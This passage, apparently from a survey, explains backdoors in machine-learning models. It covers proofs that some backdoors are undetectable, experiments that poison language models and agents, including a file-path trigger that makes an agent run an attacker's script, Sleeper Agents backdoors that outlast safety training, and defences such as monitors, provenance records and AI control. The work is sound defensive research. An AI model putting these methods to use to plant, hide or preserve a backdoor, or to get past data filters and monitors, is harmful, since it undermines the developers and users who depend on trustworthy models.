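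Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a signature check to any classifier. The model behaves exactly as before unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

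Random testing has almost no chance of finding such a trigger. If only one 256-bit string is a valid signature for a given message, a random string has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being valid. Trigger inversion, which uses the model's gradients to guide the search, must fail too, because the proof covers auditors who have the weights.

The same auditor may still detect the backdoor easily. The planter has not tried to hide the signature check, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the weights can readily discover it. An auditor could therefore know that a model has a backdoor but have no practical way to trigger it.

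Recording an attacker's triggered inputs would not help an auditor much either. Each signature is valid for only one message, so an auditor with a hundred of these inputs still cannot make a new one.

Eggen and colleagues describe related work in which Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic functions into the weights of language models. Nobody can efficiently find a trigger for these models, even with access to the weights, but the weights are not fully indistinguishable from those of a clean model.

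### White-box proofs for two small networks

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for only two types of network. Both have a single hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay as they are during training. One type, called random Fourier features, computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, which combine the results into a yes or no.

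The planter follows the training algorithm on the customer's data but supplies random numbers with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the model's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base some encryption on the same problems because they expect them to be hard even for quantum computers.

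The other type of network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The proof for this type relies on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Both proofs depend on the hidden layer being random. Proving that planted weights look clean requires an exact description of clean weights, which for these networks is a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for fully trained networks, so the proofs do not extend to them and leave open whether an efficient detector for them exists.

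The results are still a problem for a customer who wants to check a supplier's work. Even if the bank specified the data and demanded a mathematical proof that the company ran the right algorithm on it, the backdoor would survive, because the company tampered only with the random numbers.

The cosine backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the result. The backdoor may also give its owner little extra power, because, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary numerical software, and their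 statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor.

Two 2026 papers extend the idea to trained image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that no efficient test can distinguish their backdoored model from a copy of the clean one with random noise added to its weights. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard and that the clean model makes its decisions by a sufficient margin. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy copies, and they only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable. An auditor with the original file would see that somebody had altered Choudhary and colleagues' model, but not whether the change was more than noise.

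*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider range of models, including language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that this technique is far too inefficient for practical use, and that the clean models used for comparison must also contain scrambled programs. An auditor could not tell a backdoored model of this kind from a clean one, but could reject any model that contains a scrambled program.

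### A backdoor that unlimited computing would not expose

The white-box results above would not stop an auditor with unlimited time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical result, which does, for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a bell curve. It reduces n input numbers to a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot disappear.
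- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Few current models meet the conditions. Language models normally don't, because developers train the first layer along with the rest. An image classifier usually fails the condition on distances, because its later layers reduce many numbers to one score per label. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues used a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, so a program can judge how alike two pictures are by comparing their lists.

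The backdoor key is a list z with one entry, +1 or −1, for each input number. For a backdoored model M and any input x,

M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

The planter can therefore change every number in the input and get nearly the same output. In the demonstration, the planter altered a picture of an ankle boot, using a scaled-up key to make the effect more visible. The model's output for the altered picture was much closer to its output for the original than to its output for another picture of a boot. An attacker might exploit this in a system that decides whether two inputs match.

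The key makes two inputs look alike to the model, but unlike a hidden instruction in a chatbot, it does not let the planter choose what the model outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove who trained the model.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a working key by trying every list, but could not tell whether anybody had planted it, because honest models have such keys too. A random table of this shape almost always has lists that work like z, though no one can find them efficiently if the lattice problems are hard. The main difference in a backdoored model is that somebody already knows such a list.

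The two kinds of table do differ slightly, however. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between them is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also describe a quick test that achieves an advantage of that order, so the bound is nearly exact. The test adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer, because this total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored model.

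We can calculate this advantage for a first layer like the one in the demonstration, with n = 784 and m = 256. An honest table's total averages mn, or 200,704, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), or about 634. A backdoored table's total averages about 256 less. The gap is 0.4 standard deviations, so a test with a threshold halfway between the two averages would be right about 58% of the time.

That is weak evidence about one model. But an auditor might have 100 models from the same company, each with its own first layer, and know that either all or none have the backdoor. Averaging the totals would widen the gap to about four standard deviations, and the test would be right about 98% of the time. A planter would need 10,000 input numbers for every number the first layer outputs to bring √(m/n) down to 0.01.

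The most impressive demonstrations also fall outside the proof. In tests with 100 input numbers and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted key gave first-layer outputs about 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best that three search methods found. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that tables with such strong keys are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They think efficient tests might still fail to tell the two kinds of table apart, but have not proved it.

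### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. This is the screening problem, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that answer yes or no, and both of the attacker's functions must come from an agreed class:

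1. The attacker chooses an original function, f, and the probabilities with which inputs occur.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, according to those probabilities.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

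The defender can read the whole function, but can win only because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. An attacker free to choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on only a few inputs, pick one of those inputs and call either function the original. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the defender's successes in this game do not carry over directly to real backdoors.

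With unlimited computing, the defender's chances depend on the complexity of the class, which mathematicians measure by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost sure of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

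The defender's winning strategy is to predict what the original function f would output on the suspicious input. The defender samples inputs, records the given function's outputs and learns a new function from them. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which f and the backdoored function f* differ, so the learned function is close to f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the given function's output.

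Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs then has at most a one in five chance of including a changed answer. With enough votes, such samples have a negligible effect on the result, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is useless for large problems. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defender can still win if the class is easy to learn. For some classes, the defender does not have to learn anything. In a decision tree, for example, an input goes through a series of yes-or-no questions and gets its answer at the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million follows any given branch with 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 branches, a random input therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of following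 a branch that long. But a tree needs a long branch to make an exception for very few inputs, so the defender can flag any input that follows one. To do this, the defender runs the tree only once and looks at how it reached its answer.

An efficient defender cannot reliably detect backdoors when the class of functions is rich enough for cryptography. Christiano and colleagues show this for Boolean circuits, which combine simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on exactly one input and hide the change. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient screening method can work for every possible network.

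Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precisely scrambled, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense. They are interested in models that learn on their own to behave well during training and differently elsewhere. The developer of such a model has a complete record of its training, which may be enough to find the trigger even if the finished model is unreadable. Similarly, in their circuit proof, a defender with the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. They have not proved that training records would be enough, and they offer the idea as a direction for research.

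### What poisoned data cannot hide

In the proofs above, the planter controls the random numbers, the weights or the function itself. A planter who only poisons training data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a planter cannot create a trigger rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to learn.

The theorem applies when the rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, that is, through which inputs get the planted response. Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger, and let S be the attacker's labelled examples. If training on S installs the backdoor, then

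h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a good approximation of V, where B checks whether the trained model produces the payload on x. The attacker's training run has therefore learned the rule from examples. A defender who has the weights, knows the training procedure and has as many labelled observations as the attacker used can learn it in the same way. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. That rules out planting a signature check this way if the check is too hard to learn from labelled examples.

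Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93% accuracy.

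Under a hard rule, the answer depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models scored 82 to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new lists. The attacker kept a secret in both cases, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy rule.

Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers, which an auditor looking for a first sign of a backdoor does not have. If the auditor had only ordinary questions put to Khilar's capital-city model, they would label them all as non-triggers. The simplest rule that fits those labels is that no input is a trigger, and that rule would almost never be wrong on ordinary traffic. In Kaneko's experiment with number lists, it would be wrong half the time, because half of all inputs were triggers.

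Kaneko treats getting examples of triggers as a separate problem, and they might come from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an attack. In another experiment, a trigger-inversion program, which was given the exact payload in advance, helped to find them. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when the experimenter supplied correct labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

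The theorem is most useful after somebody has caught a backdoor in use. If the trigger is a writing style, for instance, an attacker can keep producing new examples, so blocking the known ones achieves little. But a defender with enough labelled cases can learn the style. On three published attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as triggers, the defender's models averaged 80 to 88% accuracy and the attacker's 79 to 90%.

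### Which planters the theorems cover

The same person can fall under several of these theorems, depending on what they control:

| What the planter controls | Models covered | What the theorem establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Any classifier | Queries cannot reveal the backdoor, but the weights may | One-way functions exist |
| The random numbers used in training | Two networks with one random hidden layer | No efficient test of the weights works | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
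| The random first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | No test has an advantage much above √(m/n) | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's power |
| The weights of a trained image classifier | Classifiers that decide by a sufficient margin | No efficient test distinguishes the model from a noisy clean copy | Sparse PCA is hard |
| The whole function | Boolean circuits | No efficient defender recognises a random trigger | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
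| Only the labels of training examples | Any model that can learn the rule | A defender can relearn the rule from labelled triggers | The defender knows the training procedure |

A company that trains a model for a customer controls the random numbers, but the white-box proofs about them apply only to the listed types of model. Someone who uploads an altered model to a public site can add a signature check, but an auditor may notice it in the weights. A developer who builds and trains a model alone could use any of these methods.

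An outsider who secretly adds examples to a training set cannot use any of the cryptographic methods if the trigger rule affects only the labels of those examples. Kaneko's theorem does not cover an attacker who also tailors the inputs to a secret key.

Most of the language-model backdoors in the earlier sections, including Khilar's phrase and the secret loyalty to a politician, came from training on planted examples. The undetectability theorems don't cover these backdoors, so a better method might find those that audits have missed. But no theorem guarantees that an auditor with full access can detect such a backdoor before anyone has seen its trigger.

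## Protection that does not depend on finding the backdoor

In 1952 the FBI advised protecting sensitive conversations with shielded enclosures or headsets, regardless of what listening devices might be present. A shielded enclosure is a metal-lined space that blocks radio waves. Its walls can be thin, because the currents that a 1700 MHz beam drives in copper stay within a few micrometres of the surface. The weak points are the doors and cable holes. With headsets, people can speak very quietly into a microphone near the mouth and listen through earphones, which leaves little speech in the room for a bug to pick up.

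Both measures work without anyone knowing whether there is a bug, but they are inconvenient and incomplete. Headsets would not have protected against the typewriter bugs of 1984, which recorded keystrokes.

An AI developer can try to keep poisoned examples out of the training data, maintain records that make tampering harder, or retrain the model in the hope of destroying any backdoor. Whoever uses the model can limit the harm it could do.

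### Limiting what the model can do

Restricting a model in use is the closest equivalent to putting it in a shielded room. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this AI control. The operator assumes the model may be compromised, gives it only narrow tasks, runs it in an isolated environment and has people review its most sensitive outputs.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar. The researchers built a backdoor that makes agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer, download and run a script that the attacker controls. The agent has to issue that command before any harm occurs, so the operator can intercept it, for instance by allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Blocking the trigger would be much harder, because the most effective trigger was any file path containing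 the word "anthropic", and an agent that never saw such paths could not work on the files.

Confirmations slow the agent down, and they help only if the reviewer can recognise the payload. A reviewer is likely to question a command that runs a stranger's script but may miss a subtle security hole in a thousand lines of new code. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control the least developed of the four approaches they review. They also suggest buying models from several developers and using one to check another's work. That costs more, and it could fail if the developers all trained their models on the same poisoned web pages.

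### How few poisoned documents are enough

Attackers can add text to a model's training data without breaking into any system. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that its developer used for training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

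The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. The same was true of fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

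Larger training sets therefore do not dilute the poison, and they give an attacker more places to put it. But gibberish is a simple payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu and colleagues tested both a more dangerous payload and the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used a normal, clean process to turn them into agents. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the original text, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger. The success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 8%, but a widely used agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker may need to succeed only once.

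This took about 500,000 documents. In a series of single runs with a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, cutting the number of documents to 2,500 lowered the rate from 20% to 1.4%. A run with 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%, so the low figures are noisy. So the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish are not a general threshold.

### Filtering and monitoring the data

A developer can filter the training text, but the filter has to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. If the attack needs 250 of them to get through, the attacker must plant 250,000. At the average document length in Souly and colleagues' experiments, those would contain 420 million tokens, which is only 0.00042% of the training text.

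The filter helps by making the attacker plant a thousand times as many documents, but if it wrongly discarded 1% of clean text, it would throw away a trillion tokens. An attacker who knows how the filter works can also write documents that pass it, and may then need only 250 again. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filter secret and dividing the work among separate teams, though they acknowledge that this slows development and could make the filters worse.

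Lamerton and Roger tested a monitor on the training data for their secretly loyal models. For each mixture of poisoned and ordinary conversations, they drew 100 at random and had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate them for concern from 1 to 5. They then counted how many of those rated 5 were really poisoned, a measure called precision:

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
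|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The counts are so small that one out of three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The decline in precision also doesn't mean that the monitor got worse, since there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. If each sample contained the expected number of poisoned conversations, the monitor gave the top rating to about 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of clean ones overall. With those rates fixed, precision would be 74%, 57% and 39% for the three mixtures, close to what Lamerton and Roger measured.

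If the poisoned share were 0.1%, as in Hu and colleagues' work, the same calculation gives only about one poisoned conversation in every 50 top-rated ones. A random sample of 100 would contain no poison 90% of the time. The developer would have to monitor far more of the data and read many more false alarms.

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable for their data, in which the model openly encourages violence on a politician's behalf, but less reassuring when the poison looks harmless. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix that mentions that a certain file path now calls for the attacker's script. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

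### Records of where a model came from

The Great Seal's origin was poorly documented. Stanley writes in an article for ASIS International that an anonymous Russian gave it to Harriman as a personal gift, while most accounts say schoolchildren did. Reuvers and Simons list dates for the gift ranging from February to August 1945. Harriman stored the seal for some months and later could not remember who hung it up or when. The week it spent with the Russian handyman, before Secretary of State George Marshall came to stay, is another gap in the record.

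The Americans were much more careful after they found the bug. A Marine guarded the study overnight, Bezjian photographed the device from several angles, and named officers carried it by hand from Paris to Washington and on to the FBI. Similar care before 1952 would have shown who had the chance to plant a bug, though it would not have revealed the bug itself. Knowing who had that chance might have been reason enough to hang the seal somewhere else.

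Banerjee and Aarne propose records of this kind for AI models. The developer would record the web address and date of each document in a dataset, the model that generated any synthetic text, and every filter applied. The files would go into storage that nobody can overwrite, and changes to a dataset would need approval from more than one person. The developer would also periodically plant known malicious samples to check that the filters still caught them. Finally, the developer would record a hash of each approved version of the weights and regularly compare it with the hash of the model in service.

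A digital signature on a model file proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly that file. This protects against someone swapping in a poisoned version later. Like a hash, it does not show that the file is free of backdoors. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the backdoored model in good faith. The signature also does not prove that the signer trained the model or that any accompanying training record is true.

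Hashes are also of little use during training, because the weights change at every step. The developer could save every version, but a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 steps would fill 1.4 million gigabytes. The developer could instead record the data, its order and the random choices, so that an auditor can repeat the training and compare the results. This would take about as much computation as the original training, and the comparison might be inconclusive, because even without tampering, two runs of the same training can end with slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on making training exactly repeatable.

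A record of the random choices does not show that they were random, and in the white-box proofs for small networks, the planter tampers only with these choices. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) describes a remedy in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the developer proves cryptographically that it followed the training procedure using them. Such proofs are still far from practical for large models. Vafa also warns that standard cryptography cannot prevent data poisoning, since the developer could follow the procedure on poisoned data.

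### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The safety training that developers already give their models may not remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting backdoors and then applying standard safety methods. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide training.

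The backdoors also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. Such a model stops misbehaving on the inputs the developers found but still misbehaves on the real trigger, so it looks safer than it is.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their work did not show whether poison in the original training text would also last. Hu and colleagues have since shown that it can. Their 4-billion-weight model hardly ever issued the attacker's command straight after its original training, because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Later clean training made the backdoor usable, and the model issued the command 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training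 on people's preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. An auditor who tested only the earlier version would have been unlikely to see the backdoor, even with the trigger.

The final rate depended heavily on how the poison was written. The documents behind these figures stated the rule in prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour gave a final rate of only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a habit of response but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact.

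Larger models also kept the backdoor better. The final rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison, planted public discussions that favoured one option over another. Later fine-tuning left about 40% of the resulting bias in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

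The results probably differ because this bias had no trigger. It affected ordinary answers, which later training can change directly. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them usually does little to change how the model responds to that trigger.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched a model's output from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. But they could measure this only because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it can't tell whether more training has removed the backdoor, or when to stop training.

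### Cleaning a model without looking for the backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor's influence without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The proofs cover even cryptographically undetectable backdoors, because the defence doesn't need to determine whether a backdoor exists.

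Vafa illustrates the idea with a calculator that has occasional bugs. Someone who wants 595 + 1431 but fears that this particular sum is wrong can pick a random number r and calculate

(595 + r) + (1431 − r)

This takes three calculations. If each has a 15% chance of being wrong, all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

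A planter would corrupt chosen inputs rather than random ones, so the defence has to ask the model only about inputs that look typical. Suppose the true answer is a weighted sum of n input numbers plus a constant, and the defender wants the answer for an input x*. The defender picks two random points, x₁ and x₂, on a line starting at x*. The method chooses them so that each point, taken alone, is as random as a normal input. If the model M is accurate on most inputs, it is probably accurate on both. The true answers lie on a straight line, so the defender can extend that line back to x*:

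answer ≈ (d₂·M(x₁) − d₁·M(x₂)) / (d₂ − d₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two points from x*. Repeating this and taking the median limits the effect of any corrupted answers. Simply averaging the model's answers near x*, a common defence called randomized smoothing, would not work, because the planter could corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

This method magnifies the model's errors, so the model must be more accurate than the answer needs to be. If d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is 1, an error of 0.01 in M(x₁) becomes an error of 0.1 in the answer. The magnification gets worse with more input numbers, because random points then tend to lie at more similar distances. To guarantee an answer within δ, Goldwasser and colleagues need the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as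 the answer. The error grows somewhat more slowly with n if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

In return, the defender needs no training data, and the number of questions does not grow with n. Training a new linear model would take at least on the order of n examples. A similar method works for polynomials, but its errors grow much faster.

Another method produces a whole clean model. It applies when a few simple patterns largely determine the true answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then uses trusted examples to measure how much each one counts, so the planter has no influence on those measurements.

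All these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of trusted examples. They also assume that the true answers have the simple form the method requires and that the inputs follow a known distribution. The defender often has to take these assumptions on trust, and the guarantee fails if either is wrong. When they hold, the result is guaranteed only to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor, so individual answers can still be wrong.

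None of the proofs covers language models. The defence needs a way to work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. This is possible in arithmetic, but it is hard to see which random questions would combine to give the capital of Peru. Whether natural language has any such structure is an open problem, according to Vafa.
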